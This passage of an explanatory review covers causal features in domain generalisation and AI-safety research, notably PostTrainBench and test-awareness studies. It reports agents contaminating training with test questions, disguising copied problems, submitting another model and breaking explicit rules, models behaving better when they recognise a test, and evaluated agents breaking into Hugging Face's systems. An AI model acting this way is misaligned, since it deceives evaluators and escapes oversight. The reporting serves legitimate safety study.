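The second classifier can therefore be more accurate than the one that produced its training labels. In theory the stable predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance, although a weak one requires more unlabelled data. The proof also assumes that stable and unstable features are independent among examples with the same label. If bad handwriting were more common in one colour within a class, the errors in the pseudo-labels would depend on colour and the correction would be wrong.

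On ColoredMNIST the method reached 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.6 before it adapted to the new domain and 89.9 for a model trained on labelled data from that domain. Gains were smaller on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on sketches was 71.8 per cent, compared with 69.7 without adaptation and 65.4 for ordinary training. On Camelyon17, a medical image set, all the methods performed about equally once properly tuned. The method is most useful where an unstable feature is strongly informative and a good invariant predictor already exists, though finding such a predictor is probably the hardest part.

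### A test on 16 prediction tasks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods for new domains on seven image data sets. Eastwood and colleagues replied that average scores hide gains in the worst domains. Nastl and Hardt asked about features instead of algorithms. If causes transfer better, a model that uses only causes should predict better in new domains, whatever the algorithm.

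They chose 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, mostly from an existing benchmark of shifts in tabular data. For each task they sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. "Arguably causal" features included these and any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Five tasks also had "anti-causal" features, which are effects of the target.

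For diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, the causal features were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks. They tuned each method on data from the training domain and picked the best models by their accuracy there. In all 16 tasks, models with all features did at least as well, within error bars, as models with either causal selection, both in the training domain and in the new one. According to the abstract, all features gave better accuracy, a slightly stronger claim than the error bars support. The size of the advantage also varied, and in the plot for diabetes, accuracies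 in the new domain span only about one percentage point.

The narrow causal sets were at a disadvantage. In two intensive-care tasks, only five of 7,491 features counted as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks, the models using causal features did little more than predict the more common answer. The arguably causal sets allow a fairer comparison because they are larger, with 1,445 features in the same two intensive-care tasks, but they did not beat the full set either.

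Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, the change in a model's accuracy between its training domain and a new one, because lower accuracy could be acceptable in exchange for stability. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped clearly less with all features than with causal features. Causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model was predicting the majority answer. All features and the arguably causal ones showed no detectable difference in 15 of 16 tasks. These results weaken the case for causal predictors more than their lower accuracy does, because causal predictors are supposed to be stable across domains.

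Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This was also surprising, because on their own these effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks. The worked example is similar at s = 2, where adding the unstable Z to X still improves on X alone.

Algorithms that look for causal structure on their own did not help. Methods such as IRM and REx did not beat ordinary models on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them. Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that infer causes from data. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features common to every set that predicts equally well across domains, returned causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm returned some in four of 14, but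 it listed the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which is surely backwards.

Nastl and Hardt accept that they probably misclassified some features, so they trained another 460,000 models as checks. They removed single features from the causal sets, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost nothing outperformed the full set except on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some subsets did better there, and all of them lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Yet that skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly, which makes it one of the best examples of a cause in the study. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result. The skill's effect may differ between domains, in which case it would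 be a true cause but not an invariant one.

### Explanations and replies

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the minimax theorem, but they argue that its assumptions seldom hold in data like theirs, and that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real benchmarks on which these methods perform best. They mention candidates such as predicting deaths from pneumonia and recognizing animals in photographs. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. Smaller classes, for instance, improved teaching in Tennessee but much less in California.

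They tentatively suggest that the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in every domain, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. It then makes sense to approximate that classifier using every available feature.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, blame hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the target. If the distribution of a confounder differs between domains, the relation between the recorded causes and the target changes too, and the first condition of the theorem fails. A feature that does not cause the target can still improve predictions by carrying information about the missing variable. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X inside every domain, but a model trained on the pooled data learned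 that Y falls with X. IRM and REx produced similar errors, and adding a feature related to the confounder improved the predictions. This fits the pattern that Nastl and Hardt found and suggests that dropping non-causal features can make predictions worse when important causes are missing.

Another reply is that most leading benchmarks cannot reveal the benefit of avoiding unstable features. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examines accuracy on the line, a pattern in which, across many models, higher accuracy in the training domain goes with higher accuracy in the new one. The paper proves that a shift capable of exposing a model's reliance on unstable features would break this pattern, but most leading benchmarks show it. In the worked example, a benchmark with s = 2 would favour the model that uses Z, and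 only one with s above 3 would expose that model's weakness.

Such shifts occur in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model could therefore miss patients who still needed a tube.

The reply is right about what a mild benchmark can show, but it does not overturn the 2024 result. The audit by Salaudeen and colleagues covered mainly image data, while Nastl and Hardt used natural shifts between groups of people and institutions, the kind many users will face. Choosing only benchmarks on which ordinary training fails could also be circular, because it would show how much causal methods help in severe shifts but not how common those shifts are. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions,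 such as a pandemic, which would partly avoid this problem because nobody picks them for their effect on a model.

A mild average shift can also hide a severe one for some people. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the usual pattern reverses. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the most accurate ones got wrong, separating out cases that were simply hard. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set. A search designed to find failures will tend to find some, so the existence of these groups matters less than their size and whether their members have something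 recognisable in common, as these do. Nobody seems to have run the same search on the 16 tabular tasks.

One recent result on tabular data looks more favourable to causality. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features from existing columns, guided loosely by an estimated causal graph. On US census data, the system kept 91 to 95 per cent of its performance when the state or the year changed. In two of three shifts, a competing method guided by correlations did worse than the raw columns alone. But the experiment compares ways of building extra features. It does not test whether using only causal features works better than using all features, so it is compatible with what Nastl and Hardt found. It supports using causal knowledge to guide modelling more than using it to decide which data to discard.

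Kostin and colleagues study what causal knowledge adds when someone has plenty of old data and a few labelled examples from the new domain. For linear regression, they show that choosing well between two candidate predictors takes on the order of 1/Δ new examples, where Δ is the difference between the predictors' errors in the new domain. Their guarantee also needs a minimum number of examples that grows with the number of features. With far fewer than 1/Δ examples, no algorithm can reliably get the full benefit of the better predictor. In the worked example, Δ is 1.5 at s = 9 but only 0.25 at s = 2, so the choice takes roughly six times as many examples under the milder shift. An invariant predictor therefore helps most when the shift is large, and a few labels are then enough to show that it helps, while under a small shift a wrong choice adds little error.

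## Tests of language models and agents, and advice to governments

Nastl and Hardt trained each model for one task, such as predicting diabetes from a fixed list of features. A language model has no such list to sort into causes and effects, because people use it for almost any task they can describe. Researchers in Tübingen mostly study language models by giving them tasks and counting successes and failures. Schölkopf's department helped build an early test of this kind, on causal reasoning, while the newer tests concern safety.

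### Inferring causes from correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, tested whether language models can work out what a set of correlations implies about causes. Zhijing Jin was at MPI-IS and ETH Zurich, and Schölkopf was one of two supervisors. Their test, Corr2Cause, calls its variables A, B, C and so on, so a model cannot rely on everyday knowledge, such as the fact that hot stoves burn people.

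Two correlated variables leave the direction of cause open, as with storks and births, but three can sometimes settle it. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, and no effects that exactly cancel, only one causal graph fits:

A → C ← B

The statement "A directly causes C" is therefore valid. Now suppose that all three variables correlate, but A and B are independent once C is known. Three graphs fit:

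A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B

"C directly causes A" is true in two of them. The test counts it as invalid, because the correlations do not guarantee it.

Jin and colleagues wrote a program that generated graphs of two to six variables and turned them into 207,972 questions, with answers that follow from graph theory. They gave the test questions to 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "valid" verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of valid statements that the model finds):

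F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9 per cent and a recall of 47.7 per cent, for an F1 of 29.1. The best score, 33.4, came from BART, a smaller and older model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only about 15 per cent of the test statements are valid. Tossing a coin for each answer scores 20.4, and answering "valid" every time, as one version of GPT-3 did, scores 26.4, less than three points below GPT-4.

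Models trained on Corr2Cause questions scored well, but their scores fell sharply when Jin and colleagues changed the wording or the letters. RoBERTa-Large fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when they reworded the statements, and to 67.9 when they reversed the alphabet so that A became Z. GPT2-Large fell from 94.3 to 32.0 when the letters changed. These changes left the logic of every question intact, so the models must have relied heavily on wording. In this distribution shift, the correct rule is known and certainly did not change, which is rarely true of hospital or census data.

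Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, got better results without any training. They split each question into the steps of the PC algorithm, which Nastl and Hardt also tried, and put the answer to each step into the prompt for the next. Five models improved, and the improvement persisted with new variable names and rewording. The models did better when led through a procedure, so at least some of their difficulty was in finding one.

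The 2023 scores are out of date because they predate today's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Jin and colleagues anticipated this and recommended the test only for models that had not seen the data. The test is also narrow, because every question states that there are no hidden variables. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can spot a missing confounder in medical records.

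### Three groups that work on safety

Corr2Cause takes both its questions and its answers from causal theory. The institute's safety groups mostly start elsewhere.

Maksym Andriushchenko's group, AI Safety and Alignment, began in September 2025 and aims to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI by technical means. According to the Tübingen AI Center, it is particularly interested in autonomous agents and wants to inform the public about what leading models can do. It also aims to understand how models generalise from their training data, which is close to Schölkopf's research.

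Sahar Abdelnabi's group, COMPASS, followed in October 2025. It works on agents that people can interpret and steer, with an emphasis on security and cooperation among agents. Abdelnabi had co-written the first paper to identify indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model will read, such as a web page.

Jonas Geiping's group, Safety- and Efficiency-aligned Learning, combines work on both subjects. In April 2026 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen published a post on AI systems that cheat, listing both Geiping and Andriushchenko. AI systems also cheated without being prompted to in one of the best-known studies from Andriushchenko's group.

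### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can do post-training, which is part of an AI researcher's job. This stage turns a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Ben Rank is a doctoral student with Andriushchenko, and Matthias Bethge is a co-author.

Each agent must improve one of four small base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on one of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing correct commands for other software. The agent has internet access and 10 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or hand in a different model. A separate language model checks each run for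 violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score.

In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at writing Python. Claude found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove likely test problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. That would have taken too long, so it restarted with 20,000. After nine hours and 20 minutes, Gemma's score had risen from 0 to 37 per cent, and the agent's fees came to $4.62.

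The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across all the models and benchmarks. The untrained base models averaged 7.5, and the official assistants that companies had made from the same base models averaged 51.1. To stop easy benchmarks from dominating, Rank and colleagues weighted each one in proportion to

1 / (official score − base score)

Even so, function calling accounts for about a third of the best agent's gain. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent's models averaged 25.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

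Much of the gain may come from better formatting. Base models often fail because they put a correct answer in the wrong form, and including a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average score to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expect that agents could reach around 30 mainly by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going from 30 to 50 would probably take harder techniques.

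Agents did beat the companies on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma to score 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent only had to improve Gemma's score on one test.

The agents cheated in several ways. In an audit of newly added agents, the checking model flagged 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data). MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 science questions, repeated ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test and in one case changed the function names, which made the copying harder to see. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official assistant instead.

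Some cases look more like mistakes. The function-calling benchmark keeps its test questions in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used that file. In another run, the same model's reasoning included the rule against using OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. More than four hours and several failed attempts later, it used the service for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

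There is only thin evidence for their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. They base it on Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6 per cent, and had no flags, while the much weaker Kimi and MiniMax models also cheated. A better supported concern is that capable agents may hide their cheating well enough to escape the checking model, which its makers say produces both false positives and false negatives.

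PostTrainBench uses no causal methods. It is useful as a record of what agents can do and how they misbehave, though the results on what they can do date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 per cent. Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1 per cent, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2 per cent early in 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) lists several later systems that raised results on the benchmark by organising the agent's work better, for instance with a shared store of data or fixed steps for planning and evaluation.

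A model's score can depend heavily on the software it runs in. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 per cent in OpenAI's own command-line program and 7.7 per cent in an open-source alternative. A score therefore reflects the model, its tools and its time limit together. The examples of cheating should stay relevant for longer than the scores, because they show that an agent can break an explicit rule during ordinary work, without anyone trying to trick it.

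### When a model recognises a test

A test may also mislead because the model behaves differently during it than in ordinary use. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied this at Microsoft, before Abdelnabi moved to Tübingen, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They call a model "test-aware" when its written reasoning suggests that it is being tested, and say they do not mean awareness in the human sense.

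Abdelnabi and Salem built 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair ask for the same thing, but one mentions a plausible website or organisation and the other an obviously invented one, such as a web address containing "mockplatform". They gave the requests to three open reasoning models, QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen, each with 32 billion parameters. Another language model picked out passages of the models' reasoning that mentioned a test. Abdelnabi and Salem then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell these passages from ordinary ones. It correctly classified 93 to 95 per cent of passages it had not seen.

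The probe supplies a direction m among the activations that goes with talk of tests. To steer a model, they found the 800 rows of its weights that best matched this direction and edited each row w:

w ← w + αm

A positive α made the model mention tests more often, and a negative α less often. In QwQ, a positive α raised the share of such answers from 18 to 58 per cent, and a negative α lowered it to below 1 per cent.

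To measure harmful behaviour, they used 150 new pairs of requests, such as requests to forge a transcript from Stanford University and from "Test University". They counted a model as complying if it called the document-writing tool with any content. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Name in the request | Unmodified | Steered away from test talk | Steered towards test talk |
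|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36 | 29 | 56 |
| QwQ | Invented | 70 | 53 | 85 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 38 | 68 | 42 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12 | 9 | 28 |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 21 | 15 | 40 |

All three unmodified models complied far more often when the name was invented. Abdelnabi and Salem think a model should behave the same way whether the name is real or invented. That seems too strict for some requests, since a forged transcript from a university that does not exist harms nobody. Because of the gap, though, a safety test full of invented names can make a model look more dangerous than it is in use.

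The steering results are harder to interpret. When steered away from talk of tests, Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful requests with real names, which suggests that the possibility of a test had made it comply less. The other two models complied slightly less when steered this way. Part of Qwen3's increase may come from disturbing its weights, because it also complied a little more when steered toward talk of tests, and the edits that suppressed such talk could be five times as large as those that encouraged it. Steering made no significant difference to compliance on the original requests or on HarmBench, an established set of harmful prompts. A language model judged those answers, and Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that it missed partial refusals.

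Steering is an intervention, but the study has no causal model of the network's internal workings, and the edit changed more than one variable. It affected both how often the models reasoned that they were being tested and how often they reasoned that the scenario was fictional. These changes could have opposite effects, since a model that thinks it is being tested may refuse a request, while one that treats the request as fiction may comply. The same difficulty arises for the theorems on causal representations when an experiment changes several latent variables at once. Abdelnabi and Salem call for finer probes or causal interventions to separate the two kinds of reasoning. That work could draw on both of the institute's lines of research.

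Reports on larger models give clearer evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi's *The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation* collects several. Anthropic found in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models, found that scheming increased when they removed this recognition from a model's reasoning and decreased when they added it. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because an early version mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

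A test and everyday use are in effect two domains, and a model that can tell them apart may behave differently just because it is being tested. The system for detecting eye disease that did worse in Thai clinics could not detect whether anyone was measuring its accuracy. Bad behaviour in a realistic test is still good evidence that a model can behave badly in use, but good behaviour is weaker evidence that it will behave well, and this evidence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

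### The UN's scientific panel

Governments need to make decisions while this evidence is still incomplete. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology for all member states. The panel is to write annual reports and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. More than 2,600 people applied to join, and Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 40 members on 4 February 2026, according to ELLIS (2026). Schölkopf is on the panel for Germany.

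The panel first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel's main concern is that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), which would put a year-old test result roughly two to three doublings out of date.

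Schölkopf's co-author Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and fears that policy will repeat the omission. The objection is more to the definition than to the findings, since Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. The panel also faces a more general difficulty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, because it needs governments to accept its work but must stay independent of them.

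The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, examines an incident caused by a test. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says three conditions for losing control were all present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

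The panel's most immediate explanation is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A single incident shows that this combination can occur outside a laboratory, but not how often it will. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. It recommends learning from aviation and medicine, which rely on incident reports, outside scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but warns that these measures may not be enough for more capable agents.

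The brief presents the joint findings of 40 people, which do not necessarily reflect Schölkopf's personal views on AI risk. It draws on research into misaligned agents and how to control them, which is much closer to the work of Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi than to causal inference.
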